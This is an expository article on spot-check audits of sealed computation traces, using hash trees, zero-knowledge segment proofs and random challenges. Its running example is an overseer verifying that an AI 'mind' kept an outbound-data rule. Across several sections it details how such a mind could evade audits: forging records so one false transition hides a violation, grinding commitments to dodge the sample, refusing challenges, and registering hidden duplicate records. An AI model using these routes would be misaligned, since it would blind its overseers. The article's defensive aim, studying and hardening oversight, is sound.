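# Random spot-check audits of committed computation as a cheaper substitute for full proofs

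## What is a spot-check audit of a computation?

In a spot-check audit of a computation, one party checks that another party's computation followed a rule by examining only a small part of it. The party that runs the computation first commits to a complete record of the run, so that any later change to the record is detectable. The checking party then picks a few stretches of the record at random and demands evidence that nothing went wrong in them. Computer scientists developed the method from the late 1990s on to catch people who claimed credit for computing they had not done.

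A harder case is a mind, whether a person's or an agent's, that runs as a program on a machine. Suppose an overseer allows such a mind to send data only to recipients on an approved list, and wants to know that it obeyed. The overseer could read the full record of the mind's thinking, but checking that record means redoing the computation, and the mind would have no privacy left. The overseer could instead demand a cryptographic proof that every step obeyed the rule. Such proofs exist and can keep the mind's thoughts private, but producing one takes far more computation than the steps it covers, so the mind would use most of its resources on proving rather than thinking. A spot-check audit reduces this computation by asking for proofs of only a random sample of the steps.

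### States, segments and rules

A *state* is everything the computation holds in memory at one moment. A computer moves from one state to the next by fixed rules, so the current state and any outside input together determine the next state. Outside input also includes clock readings, random numbers and the exact moment each message arrives. The *trace* is the full ordered record of the computation's states, with its inputs and outputs.

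Saving the state after every processor step would be impractical, so a machine saves it at intervals. The stretch between two saved states is a *segment*, and the saved state that two neighbouring segments share is a *boundary*. Boundaries make partial checking possible because someone who has the state at the start of a segment, and the inputs that arrived during it, can work out the state at the end without knowing anything about the rest of the computation.

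A *rule* is a machine-checkable condition that every segment must satisfy. Unlike "be kind," "send data only to listed recipients" can be written as a rule, provided the program has an identifiable place through which data leaves. A rule that spans many segments, such as a limit of a hundred messages a day, must be rewritten so that it can be checked one segment at a time. The program can keep a running count in the state, and the rule for each segment is then that the count goes up by one with every message and never exceeds a hundred.

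### Hashes and hash trees

A hash function turns any piece of data, however large, into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a *commitment*: a short value that fixes data without showing it. If the mind publishes the hash of a file today and produces the file next week, anyone can hash the file and see whether it is the same one. (Where outsiders might guess the contents, the mind mixes in a random string first, so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing it.)

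A single hash of the whole trace would be a poor commitment for a spot check, because the overseer would need the entire day's trace to verify one second of it. A *hash tree*, also known as a Merkle tree, avoids this problem. For example, a tree for eight saved states starts with the hash of each state. These eight hashes are the leaves, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. The leaves are then hashed in pairs, with 1 and 2 giving C, 3 and 4 giving D, 5 and 6 giving E, and 7 and 8 giving F. Hashing C with D gives A, and hashing E with F gives B. Hashing A with B gives the root, R, a short string that depends on every bit of all eight states.

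Suppose the overseer holds only R and asks for the second state. The mind sends that state along with leaf 1, D and B. The overseer hashes the state to get leaf 2, combines it with leaf 1 to get C, combines C with D to get A, and combines A with B. If the result is R, the state is the one the mind committed to. The overseer doesn't see the other states. Murugesan and Du open the second leaf of a small tree in the same way in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*. They point out that security depends on the hash function, because a cheat would have to find different values that still lead to R. With eight leaves, the mind must send three hashes along with the state. Each doubling of the number of leaves adds one more, so a tree with a million leaves needs twenty.

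### What a proof establishes

A hash tree lets the overseer confirm that it is looking at the committed record, but not that the record is correct. The overseer could check a segment's correctness by re-running it, which requires the program, the state and some computing time. A cryptographic proof lets the overseer check the segment without re-running it or seeing the state.

In the standard setting, a prover claims that a given program produces a given output on a given input, and a verifier wants to be convinced without repeating the work. Walfish and Blumberg describe the process in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. The prover runs the computation and records every intermediate value in what they call a transcript. If the claimed output is wrong, no valid transcript for it exists, so the prover only needs to show that there is one. Reading the transcript would take the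 verifier as much work as running the program, so the prover encodes it as a longer string that the verifier can test by inspecting a few random places. The prover must not know these places in advance, because it could then prepare answers to fit.

In one family of protocols, the prover must commit to the encoded string before it learns what the verifier will ask. Setty, Blumberg and Walfish explain in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* that this commitment stops the prover from altering later answers to match earlier ones. The verifier can still miss a false claim, but the chance of this is very small and can be negligible.

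A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The overseer learns that the mind kept to the rule between 14:03:20 and 14:03:21, but nothing about what it was thinking. A *full proof* is a cryptographic proof that covers every step of the computation. In 2015 Walfish and Blumberg put the prover's work at 10 to 100 times that of running the program, even for certain favourable classes of computation.

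### Commit to everything, prove a random part

In a spot-check audit, the mind saves its trace as it runs, builds a hash tree over it, and registers the root with the overseer. Registering the root before anyone knows which segments the overseer will check is called *sealing*. The overseer then draws segments at random, and this draw is the *challenge*. For each segment drawn, the mind supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the segment's two boundaries belong to the sealed tree, that the end state follows from the start state, and that the rule held in between. It proves nothing about the remaining segments. Because the overseer draws the segments only after the root is registered, the mind cannot limit its good behavior to the segments that will be checked, or repair the record once it learns which they are.

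For example, one day of a mind's computation can be divided into N = 86,400 segments of one second each. This gives 86,401 saved states, counting the first and the last, and a path from any of them to the root takes 17 hashes, or a little over half a kilobyte at 256 bits per hash. The overseer checks a sample of s = 864 segments, which is 1% of the total, or 14 minutes and 24 seconds of computation scattered over the day. The overseer does not know the number of bad segments, b, but the chance of finding one depends heavily on it. If b is 1, a 1% sample finds the bad segment one time in a hundred.

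### Two ways for a segment to be bad

A segment can be bad because the mind broke the rule, even if the computation was honest. Suppose that at 14:03:20 the mind sends a file to someone who is not on the list, and the trace records this faithfully. Each state follows from the one before, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The auditor would find the violation only by checking the rule.

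A segment can also be bad because its end state does not follow from its start state. This is called a false transition, and a cover-up creates one. Suppose the mind sends the forbidden file and then edits the trace so that the file never appears. Running the program from the recorded start of that second leads to a state in which the file has been sent, which does not match the recorded end. The mind can move this mismatch to another segment by editing more of the record, but it cannot remove it. If the first state and the inputs are genuine, and every segment's end follows from its start, then the trace shows exactly what the program does, including sending the file.

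So an overseer has to check for both rule violations and false transitions. If it tested only for violations, the mind could hide them by falsifying the record. The mind could also break the rule openly and pass if the overseer tested only the transitions. A cover-up needs at least one false transition but, unfortunately for the overseer, may need only one.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 1990s, several research projects tried to spread large calculations over strangers' computers on the internet, sometimes for pay. Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin (1999), in *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit*, asked how the organiser could tell that a paid worker had done the job. Their system rewrote a Java program so that it saved its state at intervals, and the worker's machine submitted a hash of each saved state. The verifier picked one state at random, requested it in full, ran the program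 forward to the next saved state and compared hashes. Their test job was a brute-force search for a secret exponent. Re-running a random 10% of the stretches between saved states, along with checking the first and last states, took 109 seconds, compared with 277 seconds for the whole search on one machine. The audit took more than 10% of the search time in good part because Java's debugging tools were slow.

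These experiments timed the system. Monrose and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a cheat rather than measuring it, and their calculation covers workers who cheat to save effort, not those who would spend extra effort to sabotage the result. They also assumed that the worker could not predict the verifier's random choices, that all stretches took about equally long to run, and that the program needed no outside input or random data (otherwise the programmer had to step in).

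The case for spot-checks depends heavily on the assumption that a cheating worker is lazy. A worker who skips work to save money has to skip a lot of it to save a worthwhile amount, which leaves many bad segments for the verifier to find. Walfish and Blumberg point out that auditing by sample presupposes fairly frequent errors. Unlike a lazy worker, a mind that wants to send one forbidden file may need only one bad second.

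*Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) deals with a simpler job. A participant applies the same function to each input on a list and reports only the interesting results, and the supervisor wants to know that the participant went through the whole list. The participant puts every result into a hash tree and sends the root to the supervisor, who then chooses a sample to check. When Murugesan and Du applied the method to drug screening, with ten billion scores and a sample of 1,000, it required sending about half a megabyte of data, whereas sampling without the tree would have required 20 gigabytes. The scheme assumes a sound hash function and suits lists of independent items, where one false result does not affect the next. In a mind's day, each second depends on the ones before it. Even for a docking program in which each step builds on the last, Murugesan and Du had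 to use a modified version of the scheme.

The next system, described in 2010 by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, handled outside input, which Monrose and colleagues had mostly set aside. It ran an entire operating system inside a layer of software that logged every message and unpredictable event precisely enough for an auditor to replay the run. The layer also took periodic snapshots of the state, with a hash tree over each, so that the auditor could replay any segment between two snapshots on a trusted copy of the software. Haeberlen and colleagues tried four cheats for the online game Counterstrike, and replaying the whole log exposed the cheater each time. They tested spot checks separately, on a database server, and measured the resources the checks used but not what they caught.

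Haeberlen and colleagues assumed secure hashes and signatures, messages that eventually arrive, and an auditor who has a reference copy of the software. They acknowledged that a false transition in an unchecked segment can permanently change the machine's state, and that checking later segments will not reveal the error, because each is correct given its starting state. They thought spot checks worked best where faults recur and a single fault does limited harm, where the system often resets its state, or where the risk of detection is enough to deter misbehavior.

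All three designs check for false transitions, but none checks whether correctly executed computation breaks a separate rule. In an accountable virtual machine, for example, a bug in the agreed software passes the audit because the reference copy has the same bug. In all three designs, the checker also reruns the sampled work and sees its contents. An audit of a mind keeps the commitment and the random draw, but adds a separate rule and replaces the rerun with a zero-knowledge proof. A limit that Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledged for their own machines also applies to this audit. It covers only the trace that the mind committed, so the overseer cannot see anything the mind ran elsewhere.

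## How does an audit run, from commitment to verdict?

An audit starts with the overseer setting the terms, before the mind does any thinking. The terms specify the program the mind will run, the rule, the points at which the run will be cut into segments, how many segments the overseer will draw, and the deadlines. If the mind could set these terms afterwards, it could run a different program or reduce the number of segments drawn to zero.

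In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) built an audit of this kind for language models. A language model turns a prompt into an answer by passing data through a long stack of layers. The trace is the series of intermediate results, and each segment covers about half a layer. The verifier uses its own settings to work out where to cut the trace and how large a sample to check, and never takes either from the audited party. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could leak some of the data. Lim and Yong both work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol.

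### Sealing the trace

As the mind runs, it saves its state at every agreed cut. The segments between cuts have to cover the whole run, because if the mind could leave out the second in which it sent a forbidden file, all the remaining segments would pass. An overseer who expects 86,400 segments, one for each second of a day, can reject a record that has 86,399.

The mind then commits to each boundary once, and both neighbouring segments use the same committed state. If each segment had its own start and end states, the mind could end one second with the file sent and begin the next in a state where the file never existed. Each segment would be correct on its own, so even checking all 86,400 would not reveal the jump. With shared boundaries, the jump has to fall inside a segment, where a proof can expose it. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gets the same effect by chaining proofs of a language model's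 layers. The verifier checks that the hash at the end of each layer's proof equals the hash at the start of the next.

Shared boundaries also make a careless forgery easier to find. If the mind replaces one state between two honest segments, both segments become bad, because the earlier one doesn't lead to the false state and the later one doesn't follow from it. Lim and Yong point out that a cheat who wants only one bad segment has to recompute everything after the forgery.

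The overseer also needs its own evidence of what went in and what came out, because otherwise the mind could hand over a flawless record of a day run on invented inputs. The overseer always checks the segments that touch this evidence, which are called *anchors*. Lim and Yong use two: one connects the prompt to the first boundary, and the other connects the last boundary to the answer. In a simulated service, they had the worker change the start of an answer after building the proof, and the verifier rejected the batch. A mind that exchanges messages all day can't have an anchor for every message, but it can seal a log of the messages along with the states, so that the proof for any sampled second has to use that second's messages.

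Anchors do not protect the middle of the run, since a mind can compute its last segment correctly from a false state. *Egalitarian computing* (2016) describes this problem in puzzles that make a computer prove it has done a lot of work. If the checker always inspects the final block, a cheat can alter an earlier block and carry the change forward.

Finally, the mind seals the trace by registering the root of the hash tree with the overseer or an independent record-keeper, who notes the time. Without this step, the mind could still edit the trace after the draw.

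### Drawing the sample and checking the proofs

Drawing the sample after the commitment is sealed protects the overseer only if the mind could not have predicted the draw. Wang reduces the work of an audit by checking only the layers where errors matter most. A provider could work out which layers those are, so Wang must either assume that the auditor keeps its selection hidden or accept some chance of missing a fault.

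The mind now supplies a proof for each drawn segment and each anchor. The overseer has to require proofs for exactly this set, or the mind could swap a segment that would fail for one that would pass. The overseer also has to check that every proof refers to the sealed boundaries. Otherwise, the mind could run a second of honest computation just for the audit and prove that instead.

Lim and Yong's verifier first rebuilds the list of cuts, confirms that the record is complete and that neighbours share their boundaries, and repeats the draw from its own copy of the challenge. It then confirms that the proofs cover the right segments, checks each proof against the sealed boundaries, and compares the anchors with the prompt and answer. They tested it with seven kinds of tampering, including a missing proof, an altered boundary, a different model and a different challenge, and it rejected all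 seven. These tests show that the software carries out its checks, but not that it would catch a skilled forger.

The overseer passes the run if every check succeeds and fails it otherwise. A pass establishes that the proven segments are correct. In Lim and Yong's largest test, on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-2-70B, five of the 163 segments were proven.

### The Fiat–Shamir method

An overseer that supplies the random draw has to be available at the right moment, and outsiders have to trust that it drew fairly. Cryptographers often avoid both problems with a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in the 1980s. The prover hashes its own commitment and uses the result as the challenge. Anyone can repeat the hash to check the challenge. Because any change to the data gives an unrelated hash, the prover can't pick a challenge it would like and work backwards to data that would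 produce it.

The prover can still search by trial and error, in private and as fast as its computer allows. If a false claim escapes detection with probability *q* on each attempt, the probability that at least one of *Q* attempts succeeds is at most *Q* × *q*. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies this bound to a system that lets customers of a language-model service check which model the provider ran. For each random challenge in a proof other than the choice of sample, Song allows a false claim to pass with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁶. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts against such a challenge, the probability of success would be at most 2⁻⁴², or about one in four trillion. Making that many attempts would take about 585 years at a billion per second.

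The proof of an individual segment can safely use Fiat–Shamir, but the choice of segments usually can't. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) names the condition a protocol has to meet, state-restoration soundness. Roughly, a cheat who can rewind the protocol and ask for a new challenge as often as it likes must still almost never win. A spot check that often misses does not meet this condition. If the mind has one bad segment and the overseer samples 1% of them, the chance of missing it, *q*, is 0.99.

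Fenzi's condition applies to an idealised model in which the hash is a truly random function, which real hash functions are not. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, used this gap to attack Fiat–Shamir directly. Cryptographers disagree about how far the attack reaches. Fenzi describes the affected protocols as natural, while Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the situations highly contrived, though it also says the attack rules out any general proof of security. The dispute matters for the segment proofs even if the overseer chooses the segments by rolling dice, whereas trial and error against the sample doesn't require a flaw in the hash.

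### Grinding

*Grinding* means making many candidate commitments and submitting one whose challenge misses the bad segments. If the root determines the sample, the mind can forge its record, compute the root and see which segments it would have to prove before it submits anything. If any bad segments are among them, it makes a harmless change and tries again. Putting a new random string in one leaf is enough, and computing the new root takes 18 hashes in the hash tree for a day of one-second segments. The commitment doesn't prevent this because it only prevents changes to a record after submission.

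Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They forged one boundary in an honest record, which made two of the 25 non-anchor segments bad. Their program then recommitted the forged boundary until the sample avoided both segments. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the program didn't have to rerun the model. They ran 200 trials for each sample size.

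| Segments sampled | Catch probability without grinding | Expected attempts to escape | Average attempts measured | Most attempts in any trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 |

An audit that samples ten segments should catch the forgery about two times in three, but the forger got past it after an average of three attempts, which took less than a twentieth of a second. The slowest trial took a fifth of a second. Lim and Yong also kept the forged record fixed and used 2,000 different outside challenges to draw the samples. With ten segments sampled, the forgery then escaped 33.9% of the time, close to the predicted 35%. This control tests how the samples are drawn but doesn't test a working source of public randomness.

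For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong calculated that a cheater with one bad segment would need 1.019 attempts on average to pass the audit. They didn't run the attack at that size, and the 12.5 milliseconds per attempt applies only to GPT-2. The average is so close to one because the audit checked only three of 161 segments, so it would miss a single bad segment 98% of the time even without grinding. Grinding helps a cheater more against a stronger audit. If the audit had a 99% chance of catching the cheater, passing it would take about 100 attempts, or 1.25 seconds at the GPT-2 rate.

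A large enough sample can resist grinding when much of the computation is bad. Song chooses a sample size *k* such that *Q* × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ ε, where *Q* is the number of grinding attempts, σ is the fraction of bad work that the audit has to catch, and ε is the acceptable chance of failure. If at least half of the work is bad, 105 samples keep the chance of failure below one in a trillion, even against 2⁶⁴ attempts. Song's system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in all. If only a tenth of the work is bad, each pool needs 691. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller fractions of bad work than the one chosen, so at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass.

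To catch a mind that commits a violation during only one second of a day, the same formula requires about 6.3 million draws. That is 73 times the number of segments, so a full proof would take less computation. An audit meant to catch rare violations therefore has to take its challenge from an outside source.

### Nonces, beacons and a single record

The simplest outside challenge is a *nonce*, a fresh random number that the overseer sends after the mind has registered its root. The nonce and the root together determine the sample, so the mind gets only one draw. Song's system has a similar mode, where the client or auditor must store the provider's commitment before releasing the random seed. This mode needs 153 samples instead of 315, partly because Song allows for fewer attempts and partly because he accepts a higher chance of failure, about one in a million.

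A nonce is enough if the overseer only has to convince itself. Anyone else would need evidence that the overseer didn't send the nonce early. A public randomness *beacon*, which publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule, removes much of the need to trust the overseer. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon called drand. Its operators jointly produce a value every three seconds, and nobody can predict or choose the value unless a threshold number of them collude. The paper's protocol, NoCherry, audits collections of private data, such as secret test questions for AI models, rather than traces, but the sealing problem is the same.

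In NoCherry, the data holder sends its commitment to several independent servers and names the current beacon round. The value published two rounds later determines the sample. The holder then has two to five seconds to reach every server, and servers must reject commitments that arrive too late. If servers moved late arrivals to the next round instead, one commitment could receive different samples at different servers, and the holder could show whichever it preferred. When Karamuk and colleagues ran trials without a fixed round and spread the arrivals over 1.5 seconds, the servers disagreed in half of the trials. With the fixed round, no two servers that accepted a commitment disagreed.

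A beacon alone doesn't stop grinding. The mind could register five versions of its record before the beacon value appears, then show only one whose sample misses the bad items. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, ten of 1,000 items are bad and the audit samples 100. A single commitment escapes detection with a probability of 0.35, but with five hidden commitments, the probability that at least one escapes is 0.88.

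The overseer must therefore accept only one record per obligation. In NoCherry, the overseer fixes a name in advance, which for a mind might be its identity and the date, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. The overseer also requires a receipt from every server on its list, so a single honest server can block a second version. Lim and Yong set the same condition for each request. They add that the worker must not be able to choose which past beacon round to use or get a new draw by retrying under a new session number.

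These safeguards still depend on someone recording times honestly. If all the required servers colluded with the mind, they could accept a commitment after the draw and backdate it. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different protocol, where more beacons and public logs reduce reliance on any one clock but still leave some assumption about when events were recorded. Experience with real deployments is also limited. Karamuk and colleagues ran their servers on a local testbed, and Lim and Yong's library leaves registration, uniqueness and the beacon to whoever deploys it.

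### Refusals and lost data

A refusal to answer has to count as a failed audit. Otherwise, a mind that sees its bad segment in the sample could avoid being caught by refusing. If the overseer responded with a new draw, the mind could keep refusing until a draw missed the bad segment. If the overseer recorded "no result" and let the mind carry on, the audit would never catch a mind that refused whenever its bad segment was drawn.

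Karamuk and colleagues apply this rule to every selected item that the holder does not produce. They cite a similar standard for items an auditor can't examine, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States. They also guard against disguised refusals, in which a data holder sees a bad draw, hides its receipts, blames a broken server and starts again under a new name. After each draw, the overseer asks every server what the holder registered. If the overseer finds a commitment under the agreed name, it audits that commitment, and the holder fails if it can't complete the audit. Lim and Yong require only that a service treat refusal separately from acceptance, and they leave the penalty to whoever runs the service. A softer penalty may be reasonable, but it shouldn't let the audited party try again without consequence.

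Under the strict rule, an honest mind will sometimes fail the audit. Suppose faulty storage destroys one saved state in 10,000. Proving 864 segments requires about 1,728 boundary states, so an honest mind would fail about one day in six. The overseer can't simply excuse these failures, because it can't tell whether a missing state was lost by accident or hidden on purpose.

The mind can prevent most of these losses by keeping three copies on separate machines. If the machines lose states independently and at the same rate, all three would lose a given state only once in a trillion. The mind can also rebuild a lost state by rerunning the previous segment from its saved start and logged inputs. The rebuilt state has to match the sealed hash, so the mind can't use the repair to slip in a different state. Rebuilding works only if the program gives exactly the same result every time, which it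 may not on graphics processors. When Lim and Yong repeated a language model's run on the same input, four of 20 repeats gave output that differed from the first run's.

Song recommends saving the trace on several machines before the response ends and retrying failed proofs on separate machines. Four independent tries that each fail one time in 32 would leave about one response in a million without a proof, although Song assumes this failure rate rather than measuring it. If faults remain, Song has the service publish an outage for a whole period and never excuse a single request, because a failure on one request could reveal something about the hidden computation. An overseer should also avoid individual excuses because the mind could save them for the segments it doesn't want to prove. The overseer should accept an outage only if the mind reported it before the draw and someone other than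 the mind can confirm it.

### Keeping the trace and widening the sample

The mind can't prove anything from the root of the hash tree alone, so it has to keep the trace, or enough to rebuild it, until the overseer can no longer ask for more proofs. The terms of the audit should therefore set how long the mind must keep this data, as well as how soon it must answer. Otherwise, a mind that deleted its trace after the first sample could say that nobody had told it to keep the data.

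If each state takes up one gigabyte, storing a day of one-second segments takes about 86 terabytes. A mind whose program is deterministic could hash every state but keep only one per minute, along with all the inputs. This cuts the total to about 1.4 terabytes plus the inputs, but checking each drawn segment can then require rerunning up to a minute of computation. Keeping a mind's past states is also dangerous in itself, which is a reason to delete them once the deadline has passed.

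Until then, the overseer can *escalate* by demanding proofs of more segments from the same sealed record. It may do this because a proof failed, because outside evidence suggests a violation, or because the terms call for occasional deeper checks at random. On one trace of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Lim and Yong proved the two anchors alone, then the anchors with two, five and ten random segments, and finally all 47 segments, using the same weight commitments each time. Every proof verified. Lim and Yong did not attempt to prove all segments for Llama-2-70B, and their system has no retention contract or service to enforce deadlines.

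An escalation reuses the sealed boundaries, but the mind has to reconstruct the intermediate values and produce new proofs. The overseer also needs a fresh challenge, unless it asks for every segment. The second draw keeps the first result and adds more segments to it, so it can only raise the chance of catching a bad segment. A retry would help a cheat, because it would replace an unlucky sample with a new one.

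## How likely is a random sample to catch a violation?

The catch probability depends on how many segments the trace has (N), how many are bad (b), and how many the overseer samples (s). The calculations below assume that the overseer samples after sealing, that each segment is equally likely to be chosen, and that a proof never succeeds for a bad segment.

### Counting the samples that miss

It is easier to calculate the chance that the audit misses. The overseer draws s different segments out of N, and C(N, s) stands for the number of ways to do this. The audit misses only if the whole sample comes from the N − b good segments, which can happen in C(N − b, s) ways. All samples are equally likely, so:

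miss probability = C(N − b, s) / C(N, s)

Suppose a trace has eight segments, two of them bad, and the overseer samples three. Of the 56 possible samples, 20 contain only good segments, so the audit misses both bad segments 36% of the time. If the overseer sampled seven segments, the audit would always catch at least one bad segment, because only six are good.

For large traces, it helps to go through the bad segments one at a time. The first lies outside the sample with probability (N − s)/N. If it does, the second lies outside with probability (N − s − 1)/(N − 1), and so on until there are b factors to multiply. In the small example this gives 5/8 × 4/7, which is 20/56 again. No factor is larger than 1 − s/N, which leads to a simple approximation:

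miss probability ≈ (1 − s/N)ᵇ

The approximation is close when b is small compared with N, and it never overstates the chance of catching a violation. For the eight segments, it gives a miss probability of 39% instead of 36%.

The positions of the bad segments don't affect the chance of detection, so a random audit is as likely to catch sixty bad seconds in a row as sixty scattered over the day.

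Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, compared the exact formula with measured catch rates. They damaged between 1 and 250 of 1,000 stored files and drew 2,000 random samples of each size from every damaged collection. All the measured rates were within half a percentage point of the formula. For example, with ten damaged files and a sample of 100, the formula predicts 65.3% and they measured 65.1%. The test confirms the formula for fair draws, but it did not include anyone trying to influence the draw.

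### From a target to a sample size

An overseer usually starts with an acceptable miss probability, β, and wants to know how many segments to sample. Setting (1 − s/N)ᵇ equal to β and solving for s gives:

s ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/b))

Suppose a violation makes 60 of the day's 86,400 segments bad, and the overseer accepts a 5% chance of missing it. The sixtieth root of 0.05 is about 0.9513, so the overseer needs to sample 86,400 × (1 − 0.9513), or 4,208 segments. The exact formula gives 4,207.

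Nuclear inspectors use the same formula to decide how many containers to measure when they check that a country has not diverted uranium or plutonium. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, treats it as the usual first step. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, found that the version used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exceeds the exact sample size by at most three in any case relevant to the agency's inspections. An overseer can therefore use the approximation for planning, although three extra samples matter more when each one requires a proof that takes a lot of computation.

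The table applies the exact formula to the day of one-second segments. The second column gives the probability that the 1% sample of 864 segments catches the violation, and the last two give the sample needed to catch it 95% of the time.

| Bad segments | Catch probability with 864 sampled | Sample needed for 95% | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 82,080 | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 22,365 | 25.9% |
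| 60 | 45.3% | 4,207 | 4.9% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 429 | 0.5% |
| 3,600 | over 99.99% | 71 | 0.08% |

A random sample of 1% of the day's seconds is nearly certain to catch a violation that lasts ten minutes, but it has only a 1% chance of catching one that lasts a single second. To catch that one second reliably, the overseer has to check almost the whole day.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

A sample contains s × b/N bad segments on average. If the sample and the violation are both small parts of the trace, the miss probability is roughly *e* raised to minus this average. With 864 samples and 60 bad segments, the average is 0.6 and the miss probability is about 55%. With an average of 3, the miss probability is about 5%.

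When violations take up a fixed share of the trace, b/N is constant, so the average number of bad segments in the sample depends only on the sample size. If 1% of segments are bad, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of catching one, whether the trace covers a day or a year. When the number of bad segments is fixed instead, the average depends on the share of the trace that the overseer samples. For the same 95% chance of catching a single bad minute, the overseer needs 4,207 one-second samples from a day-long trace and about 1.5 million from a year-long one.

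The best-known use of the first case is *provable data possession*, designed for people who keep files on someone else's server. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes the scheme. A dishonest server might delete files that customers rarely open and sell the space again. Downloading everything to check would be slow and expensive, so the customer divides the file into blocks before uploading it, computes a short tag for each block, and stores the tags on the server with the file. To run a check, the customer names some random blocks, and the server combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer. The customer can verify the answer without a copy of the file.

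In the journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese and colleagues consider a file of 10,000 blocks in which the server has corrupted 1%. Checking 460 random blocks, or 4.6% of the file, detects this with more than 99% probability. In a file of a million blocks with the same 1% corrupted, 460 blocks would be less than 0.05% of the file, and the probability of detection would still be just over 99%. Sampling also cut the time to check a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

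*Data availability sampling* needs even fewer samples because the violation has to be larger. It lets blockchain users check that all the data in a block of transactions is available without downloading the whole block. The publisher first adds redundant data, so that anyone can rebuild the block unless about a quarter of its pieces are missing. According to *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018), a user who requests three random pieces of a block that can't be rebuilt finds a missing one about 60% of the time, and 15 requests raise this to about 99%. These probabilities are nearly the same for a block with about 4,000 pieces and one with about 260,000.

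Both methods work because a cheater gains little from a small violation. A server that deletes one block, for example, frees almost no space. But small losses can still matter to the customer. Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing a single bit can ruin an encrypted file, and that sampling alone doesn't protect satisfactorily against such losses. They therefore store the file with enough redundancy to repair small losses. An attacker then has to corrupt many blocks to do lasting damage, and a sample is likely to detect that.

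A mind's overseer can't copy this solution directly. Redundancy can restore a lost block, but it can't recall a forbidden message after the mind has sent it. (Full proofs also use redundancy, but to expose a single false step rather than to repair it.)

### The violator chooses the number of bad segments

The overseer chooses s, but b depends on how the mind cheats. The table's row for 60 bad segments applies if the mind sends forbidden data for a minute and leaves every second of it in the record. If the mind forges the record so that the minute looks innocent, there may be only one bad segment, the false transition where the forged part begins. The overseer therefore can't infer which row applies from how long the forbidden behavior lasts, and should plan for the first row unless something forces the mind to spread a violation over many segments.

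The IAEA makes a similar assumption about the countries it inspects. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) calculate the probability of detection for every way of diverting a given amount of material and report the lowest. In one invented but realistic enrichment plant, inspectors measure 44 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. The strategy least likely to be detected includes taking 59.8 kilograms from the 500 cylinders, almost exactly what one cylinder holds. The inspectors catch this part of the diversion 8.8% of the time, which is 44 divided by 500.

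Inspectors can select a tampered container and still miss the tampering because their instruments have a margin of error, a problem that cryptographic proofs mostly remove. Bevill and colleagues therefore combine the chance of selecting a bad item with the chance of recognising it. If an overseer's check detected only half of the bad segments it examined, the 1% sample would catch at least one of 60 bad seconds about 26% of the time instead of 45%. A cheat facing an imprecise instrument may also prefer many small violations to one large one. An exact check removes that option, because a segment either satisfies the rule or doesn't, and each additional bad segment makes detection more likely.

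Proofs that tolerate rounding errors can bring back some of this imprecision. The proofs that Lim and Yong used for language models accept a range of results for one operation, normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. Lim and Yong have not shown that every result within this range leads to the same answer. Their catch probabilities apply only to segments that the proof would reject.

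### Repeated audits

An overseer has more than one chance to catch a violation that recurs. If each audit independently catches it with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* audits catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In Lim and Yong's test on Llama-2-70B, each audit sampled three of 161 segments, so *p* was about 1.9% for a single bad segment. They calculate that 37 audits give a 50% chance of catching it and 160 give a 95% chance. These figures apply to a fault that is present every time, such as skipping the same layer in every answer.

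Suppose a mind breaks the rule for one second every day and the overseer samples 1% of each day. The overseer has a 50% chance of catching it within 69 days and a 95% chance within 299 days, by which time the mind may have sent hundreds of forbidden files.

A violation that happens once appears in only one day's record, so auditing later days can't catch it. The overseer can still escalate by drawing more samples from the old record, but it should skip the segments already proved. If every draw came from the whole day, a 95% chance of catching the violation would take 299 draws and about 258,000 proofs, three times the number of segments in the day. If each draw skips the segments already proved, 95 draws are enough, and 100 cover the whole record.

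### When several computations share a draw

Proving several computations together can save work but can also reduce the number of independent draws. Lim and Yong combined up to twelve TinyLlama requests into one trace, in which each segment contains the same part of the model's work for every request. They drew two of the 45 non-anchor segments at random and proved them along with the anchors. They estimated that twelve separate proofs would take about 6.5 times as much proving time as the shared proof, but in the shared proof all twelve requests passed or failed on the same two drawn segments.

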